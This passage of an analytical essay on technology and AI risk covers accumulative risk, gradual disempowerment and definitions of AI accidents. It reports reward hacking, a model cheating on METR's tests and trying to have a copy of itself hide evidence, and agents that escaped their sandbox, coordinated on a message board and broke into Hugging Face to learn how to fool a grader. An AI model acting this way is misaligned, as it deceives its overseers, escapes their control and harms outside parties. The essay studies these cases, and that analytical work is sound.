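The philosopher Andrew Feenberg objected that Ellul mistook one way of designing technology for technology itself. In *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991) and later books, he argued that engineers can nearly always choose among several workable designs, and that social interests help decide which one they build. Once people are used to the chosen design, the choice looks like a technical necessity. Feenberg also called technology ambivalent, but he meant that it could develop in different directions depending on who made the decisions.

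One of his examples is the steamboat boiler. More than 5,000 people were killed or injured in American steamboat explosions between 1816, when someone first proposed regulation, and 1852, when Congress passed an effective law. Safer boilers were possible for much of that time, but boat owners did not want to pay for them. Wall thickness is now part of what makes a boiler good, and no engineer today would describe it as a concession to passengers.

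Feenberg makes the same point about child labour. Factory owners in nineteenth-century Britain warned that they could not afford to do without children, and some of their machines were the right size for a child. After Parliament restricted child labour, manufacturers designed machines for adults. Few people would now call the absence of children from factories a drawback of progress or a loss of efficiency. This is a good answer to Ellul's first and third theses, since both the drawback and the connection between harm and benefit depended on a design that people later changed.

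Cities can also change course. For about seven months in 2006, Stockholm ran a trial that charged drivers to enter or leave the centre. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, and the city's residents then voted to keep the charge. A charge would have had the same effect in the imaginary town if travellers had disliked it more than an extra ten minutes on the bus.

But Stockholm already had good trains and buses. A city whose homes and offices had spread out over fifty miles of motorway could not get people out of their cars in seven months. Feenberg shows that people can steer technology, but the boiler law he uses as an example took 36 years to pass. Van de Poel recommends a position between Ellul's and Feenberg's, that technology and society change each other. He agrees with Collingridge that some technologies become very hard to alter, and he expects any redesign to bring surprises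 of its own.

### Whether anything could refute it

If a new technology does obvious harm, Ellul's followers can say that he predicted it. If it does no harm, they can say that the harm has not appeared yet. If engineers repair the harm, they can say that the repair is a new technique with harms of its own. Reverse adaptation has the same weakness, because a critic can treat satisfied users as people whose desires have already adapted to the system. These claims fit every result, so they don't help us decide which technologies to worry about.

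The objection succeeds against the general theory but does not apply to every argument of this type. Anyone can test the claim about the town by timing the journeys. A critic of another system can meet the same standard by naming a mechanism that others can check, as Hirschman's objection requires.

### Accumulative risk from AI

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applies this form of argument to AI. The paper appeared in *Philosophical Studies* the following year. It concerns existential catastrophes, which would either kill off humanity or do permanent damage to its prospects. Many writers expect such a catastrophe to come suddenly, from a machine far more intelligent than any person. Kasirzadeh calls that a decisive risk, and contrasts it with an accumulative risk, which builds up in four steps:

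1. Many different AI systems cause local disruptions, none of which threatens humanity.
2. The disruptions spread along particular connections, for example from financial markets to governments.
3. They make one another worse. A government increases surveillance, its citizens resist, and it responds with more surveillance.
4. Institutions lose their ability to recover, until a fairly small shock brings about a general collapse.

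She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and the world has split into two rival economic blocs. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust the news cannot agree on what is happening, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

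The story shows how the steps might fit together, but it is not evidence that they will. Kasirzadeh supports it by comparing it to power cuts and market crashes that spread from small faults, and calls for computer simulations to test it. One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That supports the claim that a collapse would spread, but not that it would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. She replies that the complexity is realistic and is a reason to monitor it. This is sensible, but someone still has to find out what level of disruption is dangerous.

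Much of the harm in Kasirzadeh's story is also deliberate. Criminals break into household devices, terrorists design germs, and somebody attacks the power grids. This is misuse, so the story does not show that AI could destroy a civilisation merely by working as its makers intended.

Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, offers a better example of accumulation in a comment on another paper about AI risk. Before a financial crisis, many banks gradually reduce the cash they hold in reserve. This seems safe for a long time because a bank that runs short can borrow from another, so its shortage does not lead to stricter rules. When reserves are low everywhere, one shock can bring down many banks. Regulators of such a system may have no small disasters to learn from, whereas airliner regulators could learn from each crash.

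Vredenburgh also explains why being cautious about each decision may not be enough. Suppose a regulator rejects any AI system with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each new system has a chance of 1 in 100,000. The regulator will approve them all, and if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe after 10,000 approvals is about 9.5%. It is unclear whether the rule "avoid serious risks" applies to each approval or to all of them together, and Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will consider the long-term total. One answer is to limit the total risk and divide it among the applicants, as governments do with fishing quotas. This is harder for AI because nobody has an estimate comparable to those that governments have for fish stocks.

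### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could cause harm without criminals or rebellious machines. Ordinary people influence an economy, a culture or a state explicitly, such as by voting, striking or boycotting a shop, but also implicitly, which the paper considers more important. Shops sell coffee that people like because those people have money, and most have money because employers need their work. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to shoot.

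If AI systems become better and cheaper than people at nearly all of this work, the implicit influence people have through it weakens. Companies that insist on human judgement lose business to those that don't. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and it can replace reluctant police with machines. Films, news and friendships increasingly come from AI systems, so ideas that harm people may spread without people passing them on.

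Kulveit and colleagues think that the usual remedy, having one institution correct another, can backfire even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asked. If the state taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people are protected from poverty but depend on a government that no longer depends on them. The companies can also use their growing wealth to influence that government. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say in anything important. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until they cannot afford to live.

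*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than one. That description fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument better than Kasirzadeh's story.

Their evidence concerns the present and the past. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century. This shows how much income could be lost, but also that a century of earlier automation did not reduce labour's share. They reply that earlier machines replaced particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the rest, whereas AI may learn the rest as well. The size of the loss would then depend on how much of the remaining work AI learns to do.

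Kulveit and colleagues also point to countries that live on oil revenue instead of taxes, whose governments tend to pay less attention to their citizens. Norway is an exception. It found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Pensioners also complicate the argument, since they do little paid work but have a great deal of political influence. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet tried to do without human workers entirely, so none of these comparisons can settle the question.

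The paper's proposals include limits on what AI systems may decide or own, higher taxes on AI profits, and faster and more representative forms of democracy. But if only one country adopted strict limits, it might fall behind its rivals, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has a convincing plan.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both papers for what amounts to technological determinism. He argues that they describe a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition, though disruptive technology has often provoked revolt. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. He expects further conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people who lose their jobs or freedom to it. He also expects different results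 in the United States, China and the European Union, because their laws and institutions differ.

Jedlička adds that warnings about AI can change what happens, much as Merton thought Marx's forecast had helped workers to organise. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social upheaval caused by the expectation of very powerful AI. Such an upheaval might stop the technology from ever arriving.

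Jedlička overstates his case when he says that the two papers consider only feedback that makes the danger worse. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and mentions the point at which stabilising forces can no longer contain the damage. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice the problem and act together, and answer that companies and states would gain more and more power to discourage them. Jedlička is more justified in saying that neither paper examines how protest movements form or when they win.

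His examples also fit the argument he is attacking. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the machine-breakers, and the machines stayed. The screenwriters won some protection, but only because the studios still needed people to write scripts. If AI could write them just as well, a strike would cost the studios nothing. In a version of Collingridge's dilemma, resistance is therefore most likely to work while employers and governments still depend on people, which is also when the harm is hardest to see.

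Jedlička's own account is also difficult to refute. He says the outcome of a revolt is impossible to predict, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts them. Decades without a revolt would therefore not count against his account.

Kulveit and colleagues do better here because they propose things to measure, including labour's share of national income, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much elections still affect policy. If their argument is right, elections should affect policy less as labour's share of income falls. If wages fell to a small part of a country's national income and voters could still remove a government and change its policies twenty years later, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

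## What makes an event an AI accident

Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI systems that do exactly what their owners want. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener worried much earlier that a machine might follow its owners' instructions exactly and still not do what they wanted. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he warned that people who cannot stop a machine in time must be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

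One of his examples is a bottle factory with a program that maximises production. The owner may go bankrupt with a stock of bottles nobody will buy before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Another is a program that learns when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning a game differ from what the country wants, the program may win on points even though the country is destroyed.

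The factory owner states his purpose badly and discovers the mistake too late. With a weekly stock count, he would have lost only a few pallets of bottles. Wiener expected late discovery to become more likely with machines that learn. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, the draughts programs of his time could beat the people who had written them, and he thought designers would lose track of how such programs reached their decisions.

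### Three ways a design can go wrong

An AI accident is unintended harm from an AI system's behaviour, as opposed to harm from deliberate misuse. Most modern AI systems learn from examples or rewards instead of following rules written by people. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave an influential early definition for such systems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They called accidents "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from poor design, and sorted them by where the design went wrong. They illustrated this with an imaginary office-cleaning robot that learns from an objective function, a formula that scores what it does.

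| What went wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The designer chose the wrong objective | Side effects | Knock over a vase that is in its way |
| The designer chose the wrong objective | Reward hacking | Disable its camera so that it finds no mess |
| The objective is right but too costly to check often | Oversight | Throw away a phone that somebody dropped |
| The objective is right but the robot learns badly | Unsafe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
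| The objective is right but the robot learns badly | Changed conditions | Use office methods on a factory floor |

A designer can penalize the robot for breaking the vase, but it could also damage the walls, the sockets and much else. Amodei and colleagues consider a general penalty that grows with *d*(*sᵢ*, *s₀*), the distance between the office's present state and its starting state. A robot with this penalty would score better if it stopped people from moving their own chairs. The designer could instead compare the office with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can also cause damage, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

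Amodei and colleagues also describe accidents as "harmful and unexpected results". De Zwart's objection applies here too, since a company that tests self-driving cars on public roads may well expect a crash without intending one.

### The Uber crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or another object. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside marked crossings. The crash could fit Amodei and colleagues' category of changed conditions, since the software encountered a situation it could not handle.

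Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, argue that such explanations stop too early. Uber had put a human operator behind the wheel, but she was looking at her phone. Managers could check operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did. Raji and Dobbe say that the US National Transportation Safety Board officially attributed the crash to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". In fact, the board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and the company's poor oversight as a contributing factor. In both accounts, the investigators put more weight on the operator and Uber than on the software.

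Raji and Dobbe find a similar pattern in the 2016 crash of a Tesla into the side of a lorry in Florida. The driver could have braked at any time, so the car had a safeguard that technically worked. But he had come to rely on the automation, and the car did a poor job of checking whether he was paying attention.

Three or four cases cannot show how often institutions are to blame, and one of Raji and Dobbe's cases harmed no patients. A Texas cancer centre spent $62 million on IBM's Watson, a system for recommending treatments, and closed the project before using it on patients. But their criticism exposes a fault in the 2016 definition, which requires an accident to come from poor design and so excludes a death that results from poor supervision. It seems better to define an accident by the harm and by what people intended, and to leave the cause to investigators.

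Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that people who sort AI risks into accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would ask whether the risk would have stayed much the same if one person had behaved differently. In the Uber case, engineers had turned off the car's emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make it look worse than its competitors. They wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. More cautious engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

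Zwetsloot and Dafoe call such causes structural, and they use the word in two ways. In the Uber case, the structure helps to explain an accident. In their other examples, it produces harm without any accident or misuse, as accumulative risks may also do. For example, if AI helped one country track another's missile submarines, the second country might strike first in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. "Structural" therefore describes a kind of cause, not a third kind of event alongside accidents and misuse, and an accident can have structural causes as well as technical ones.

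### Whether a learned system can malfunction

Unlike a train, a learned system rarely has an agreed standard of correct behaviour. Its designers usually specify a score and some training data, and no document lists the right response to every situation.

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* how OpenAI trained a program in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for getting ahead, and the researchers used those points as the reward. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it steered the boat in circles to hit them. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20% more on average than human players.

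The program did very well by the measure of its reward but failed to do what the researchers wanted. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) say in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that a program of this sort "is simply doing what was specified". Philosophers disagree about function in a similar way. Ruth Millikan and others hold, roughly, that a thing's function is whatever it was selected for. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because hearts survived by pumping. On this view, the program's function was to circle the lagoon, since training kept that behaviour for the points it earned. If a designer's intention determines the function instead, the program malfunctioned.

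The two theories seldom conflict over a car's brakes, because engineers select a brake design for its ability to stop cars. In machine learning, an automatic process makes the selection, and it can select something no engineer had in mind.

The disagreement can also concern real harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) discusses a program that American health services used to select patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's cost as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients cost less than white patients with equivalent conditions, because of inequalities in American health care, so the program underestimated their needs. An engineer who checked only the cost predictions could have judged the program sound. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who exposed the problem in 2019, calculated that correcting it would raise the share of Black patients among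 those receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

"Malfunction" need not be just a name for results we dislike. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests comparing Π, all the policies, or ways of behaving, that a system could learn, with Π_H, the smaller set that people would accept. A specification fails if the highest-scoring policy lies outside Π_H. We can know that setting fire to the boat is outside Π_H without listing everything in the set, and the same goes for giving sick people less care because of their race.

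Some cases are borderline. Image recognition programs can rely on patterns that help identify objects but that people cannot see. Someone can then make a program misclassify a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that these patterns are the wrong ones to use only by a human standard, and that programs trained to avoid them become less accurate. Accuracy may matter more than resistance to such changes when sorting holiday photographs, but a hospital would reasonably refuse a scanner whose diagnosis could change because of a few altered pixels.

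### Scoring a model that cheats

In June 2026 the difficulty affected an attempt by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test included more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

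METR calls it cheating when a model does better by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model's unfinished submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to mark it. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

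| How METR counts the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. The middle estimate is so uncertain partly because discarding the cheating left no data for several of the long tasks. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. If cheating counts as success, the estimate measures how well the model gets a pass mark rather than what an employer would want to know.

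METR had a clearer standard than the boat researchers because it could point to rules the model had broken. But it also suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, and it is harder to say that a model broke a rule nobody wrote down. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the findings before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result. In its own document on the model, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI also admits "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

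The cheating hurt nobody, so it was not an accident. It could contribute to one if a company trusted an inflated score, much as the makers of the Comet trusted their fatigue test.

### Breakdowns as part of experience

Users often encounter such failures before any investigator does. Postphenomenology, the school of philosophy that Don Ihde founded, studies how particular technologies shape people's experience of the world, such as how glasses change what a short-sighted person sees. Its account of failure draws on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. A carpenter thinks about the nail and notices the hammer only when it breaks. For Ihde, the broken hammer is just an object in the way.

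Possati (2024), in *Mediation and Anti-Mediation*, objects that this puts too much emphasis on use and function. He thinks that a breakdown also shapes how people relate to a technology and to the world. His example is a graphic designer he calls Emma, who confided in a mental health chatbot called Woebot. When she wrote that she felt hopeless, it suggested breathing exercises. Possati says we can see this as a harmful error, but also as the moment when Emma lost the illusion that a machine could save her. He compares breakdowns to vaccines, because a small failure may protect people from what he calls anti-mediation, in which a technology takes over too much of their lives.

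Possati is right that Emma's experience of the chatbot includes its failure. But by his own account she ended up lonelier, and someone in greater danger might have been seriously harmed. People can also learn from a breakdown only if they notice it. A broken hammer is obvious, but a chatbot's wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one, and the patients whom the health program passed over had no way of knowing that it had done so. His argument is therefore a better reason for designers to make failures visible than to tolerate them.

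### When the system plans

Unlike a falling stone, an AI system may plan several steps towards a goal, and some of those steps may do harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts harm as an accident only if neither people nor AI systems realise what their decisions will lead to. If a system knowingly acts against its developers' intentions, the paper calls this misalignment instead. But if only the intentions of the people who built or ran the system count, harm that the system planned is still an accident as long as those people did not intend it.

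We would not call a warehouse fire an accident if a resentful clerk set it, because the clerk intended it even though the owner did not. Whether an AI system can intend anything as a person does is disputed, but engineers can still test whether a harm was part of its plan. If a robot breaks a vase, they can move the vase and run the robot again. If the robot takes the same route, the breakage was a side effect. If a system disables an alarm, they can add a second one. If the system disables that one too, disabling alarms is probably part of its plan.

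By this test, GPT-5.6 Sol's extraction of the hidden code was probably a means, since its only obvious use was to get the answer. METR also mentions incidents at OpenAI in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Grouping such behaviour with a sticking valve would be misleading without further explanation.

Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and METR could read this reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol. It is useful evidence, but an investigator should not rely on it alone. Williams and Yampolskiy mention patients whose brain halves could not share information. One half would confidently invent explanations for what the other had done, and an AI system's explanations may be no more reliable.

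It therefore seems best to call a harm an accident if no person intended it, and to record separately whether the system planned it. The designers' intentions alone do not determine whether a harm was an accident, because a user may have intended it. A robbery committed with a stolen car is no accident, even though the car maker did not intend it. If a user tells an AI agent to get a rival's prices "by any means" and it breaks into the rival's computers, whether this is an accident depends on whether the user meant to include breaking in.

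Negligence makes the word "accident" even harder to apply. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger objects to sorting existential risks into accidents and misuse. One reader takes him to mean that much of the danger comes from negligence, which falls between the two. Another, Rohin Shah, replies that "accident" does not excuse anyone when it refers to a product, since people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah's usage is more convenient because investigators can call a crash an accident before deciding who was careless.

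### Official definitions of an AI incident

Regulators need definitions they can apply before anyone has settled what a system's purpose or plans were. Perset and Aranda (2024) drafted one for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. Under their definition, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which harm results, directly or indirectly, from the way people develop or use one or more AI systems, or from a malfunction in them. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. If harm could plausibly follow but has not, they call the event a hazard, a category that includes near misses.

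The European Union's AI Act has a narrower category, the serious incident. According to *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI*, a guide to the rules in the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna, this too can result from a system's ordinary operation or from a malfunction.

| Question | AI accident | OECD incident | EU serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must there be actual harm? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must the system malfunction? | No | No | No |
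| Does deliberate misuse count? | No | Yes | The definition does not mention intention |
| How bad must the harm be? | Any harm | Any harm of the listed kinds | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law |

Neither official definition requires a malfunction, so a regulator does not have to decide what a learned system's function is. The OECD's wording also covers the health program, which harmed people gradually rather than in a single event. But OECD incidents include frauds and other deliberate harms, so counting them does not give the number of accidents.

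Williams and Yampolskiy tried to separate accidents from malice in another public database, and found some malicious intent in only 8 of 92 incidents. That count may still be too high, because in two of the eight they attributed the malice to software. One was a video game program that exploited a bug to overpower human players, and the other was a set of Wikipedia bots that made competing edits. Lists of incidents also record structural harm poorly, because such harm may have no date or place.

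The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the EU definition are vague or undefined. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced draft guidance that September, but Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz object in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (2026) that the draft assumes a single system and a single occurrence. They mention German petrol stations whose pricing programs reacted to one another, raising prices without explicit agreement. Perset and Aranda's definition allows for such interactions.

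The OECD definition is not law, and Perset and Aranda leave each country to decide how much of it to adopt. The EU definition comes with legal duties. A company that supplies a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 if somebody has died. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The reporting rule will probably have little effect before then.

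The EU AI Act has a separate reporting duty for companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face, was reportable under the Act, but future incidents may not be.

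## Accident theories tested on complex AI systems

A legal definition of an AI incident sets out what companies should report, but doesn't explain why incidents happen. Several writers have borrowed an explanation from Perrow, who expected system accidents wherever a system is both complex and tightly coupled. For years they had to illustrate it with fairly small mishaps. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to work through a task in many steps, choosing its own methods. Investigators could read much of what these agents had written, so the case is unusually well documented.

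### Applying Perrow to AI

In 2018 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued that even narrow AI applications were often opaque, connected to other systems and used in competitive conditions, so their failures could spread quickly and be hard to contain or even notice in time. Opacity corresponds roughly to Perrow's complexity, and the speed at which failures spread to his tight coupling. Competition is a different sort of cause, because a company that hurries to beat its rivals may skip tests, which also makes ordinary component failures more likely, in simple products as well as complex ones.

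AI models are also opaque in a new way. The operators at Three Mile Island had no gauge for the water in the reactor, and one would have helped them. Engineers can already read every number inside an AI model, but they usually cannot say what the numbers mean.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) combined Perrow's theory with research on high reliability organisations. They examine an AI system's surroundings, including how quickly its output takes effect and whether a person could correct it first. On this approach, a program can be loosely coupled in a hospital where it suggests doses to a nurse, who can question them. The same program can be tightly coupled in a hospital where it controls the pump directly, because the nurse may discover an error too late to correct it.

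*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) adds availability and incompleteness to Perrow's complexity and coupling. AI models are available to almost anyone, while few people can obtain a reactor. They are incomplete because developers release them when they work only up to a certain level of accuracy and may fail in unfamiliar conditions.

Availability matters because more copies of a program create more chances for an accident. A serious accident that is unlikely in any one copy can be close to certain across 100,000. Incompleteness is less relevant to Perrow's theory, because a program that gives wrong answers is an unreliable part regardless of what it is connected to.

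In 2023 Bianchi and colleagues judged that AI was complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems passed one model's output to another. They expected the coupling to tighten and suggested keeping it loose. For example, a self-driving car that takes spoken orders could ask the driver to confirm them. They also wrote that AI systems could not yet start tasks they were not designed for, which is no longer true.

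Their evidence for system accidents is weak. They mention a translation program that turned "good morning" into "attack them" and got an innocent man into trouble. That was one faulty output followed by a sequence of events anyone could imagine, so Perrow would call it a component failure accident. They also say that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had outlined, though he excluded it as avoidable. The 175 billion adjustable numbers in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, do not show that it is complex in Perrow's sense, which concerns unplanned interactions rather than size.

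Kroll and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same disasters. They argue that people knew about the dangers before Chernobyl and Challenger and did not act, so it is a misconception that these accidents were freak results of unforeseeable interactions. They blame constant rush, weak internal controls and a dislike of bad news, and they want AI companies to reward curmudgeons who look for faults. But they also cite Perrow for the idea that designers would probably have removed a failure if they had foreseen it. Both views can be right about the same accident if the people who knew of the danger could not redesign the system.

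None of these four works compares accident rates in AI systems that differ in complexity or coupling, as Wolf and Berniker did for petroleum plants. Maas and Bianchi and colleagues argue largely by analogy, Williams and Yampolskiy propose a way to sort systems, and Kroll and colleagues match organisational faults to past disasters. The four works give reasons to expect system accidents in AI but do not show that AI has more of them than other software.

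### What happened in July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. The agents that broke into it were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tests of hacking skill. In each test, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI ran the tests with some safeguards turned off to find out the most its models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment without internet access. Many agents shared a package store on OpenAI's network, from which they could fetch software.

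OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and its summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give most of this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, left notes for one another in the package store | No response on record |
| 26 May | Used the store to reach the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw messages and forbidden internet access |
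| 26–27 June | During ExploitGym tests, took administrator control of the store | After an alert, staff traced the activity to the tests and decided they need not stop them |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it stopped working | OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the known gaps and resumed testing |
| 8–9 July | Found new ways to leave messages and reach the internet | No response on record |
| 10–11 July | Found login details for Hugging Face accounts that were exposed online, then broke into its servers | No response from OpenAI |
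| 12–13 July | Spread further through Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Were still active inside OpenAI's network | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| 19–21 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | After another alert, OpenAI began stopping the tests, connected the two cases and announced its part |

The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI says the events did not affect its own customers' data.

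Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and records. Two of them work for METR and one for Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. They found that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the new message board. Those agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

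The board began when one agent, stuck on an impossible task, left a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. Agents began to divide up the work, hand out assignments and veto one another's plans. When the attack accelerated on 11 July, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but they had to agree the questions with OpenAI, which could also remove non-public details. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The formal period of their work began on 26 June, though nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's staff responded well, so the evidence on both comes mainly from OpenAI. Its admissions about missed warnings are fairly credible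 because they are embarrassing, but its claim that the circumstances were rare deserves more suspicion.

### What the agents were after

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for the test answers in Hugging Face's data. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In August, OpenAI still described the search for solutions online as a main cause. Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents focused more on the grader, the program that would score their work, than on the answers.

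Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had been told that any method except the intended one would fail, and a published paper on ExploitGym described a check on the method. The agents concluded that a grader would read the records of their work and disqualify them. They wanted to learn how the grader worked so they could fool it, and hoped records of earlier tests on Hugging Face would contain clues.

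The investigators had AI agents list the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The classifying agents found an interest in the grader in 97 cases and an interest in solutions or earlier attempts in 89. The main motive was understanding the grader for about 60 agents and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. These figures are rough because the classifying agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully.

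OpenAI's summary supports the same conclusion, though. According to the summary, many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag, when they had little reason to steal the answer. The attack also did nothing for the agents' own goal, because the grader OpenAI actually used checked only the flag, and they could have submitted their answers on the first day.

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar objects to accounts that use words such as "giddy" to make the agents sound like people. The objection is fair, but investigators still need a way to explain why the agents did one thing rather than another. They can say that an agent believed something and mean only that its written reasoning stated it and its actions were consistent with it.

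### Component failure or system accident?

The break-in was an accident because no person intended it, even though the agents planned much of it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's diagnosis of "normal accident" to it.

Considerable evidence supports that diagnosis. OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their tasks. None of these alone would have led to the attack. The package store was a common connection of the kind Perrow warned about. It was partly meant to limit the agents' contact with the outside world, but this safety measure became their way out, much as a safety plate blocked the coolant at the Fermi reactor.

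But the combination was probably not rare. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, and ExploitGym's creators had said that some were impossible. OpenAI had trained the main model to persist. With so many agents, even unusual behaviour was likely to appear. Suppose OpenAI ran 20,000 agents with the tasks spread evenly among them, so that about 4,400 had unsolved tasks. If each of those had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of trying to break out, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 99%.

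Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. An unsolved task may be very hard rather than impossible, but agents still could not finish it by the permitted route.

The opacity that Maas described played a smaller part than one might expect. The agents wrote their plans in abbreviated English on OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI's staff could have understood any one message, but nobody was reading the messages as they appeared. The difficulty was the quantity of text. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them very long, and used about $400,000 worth of computing to analyse them.

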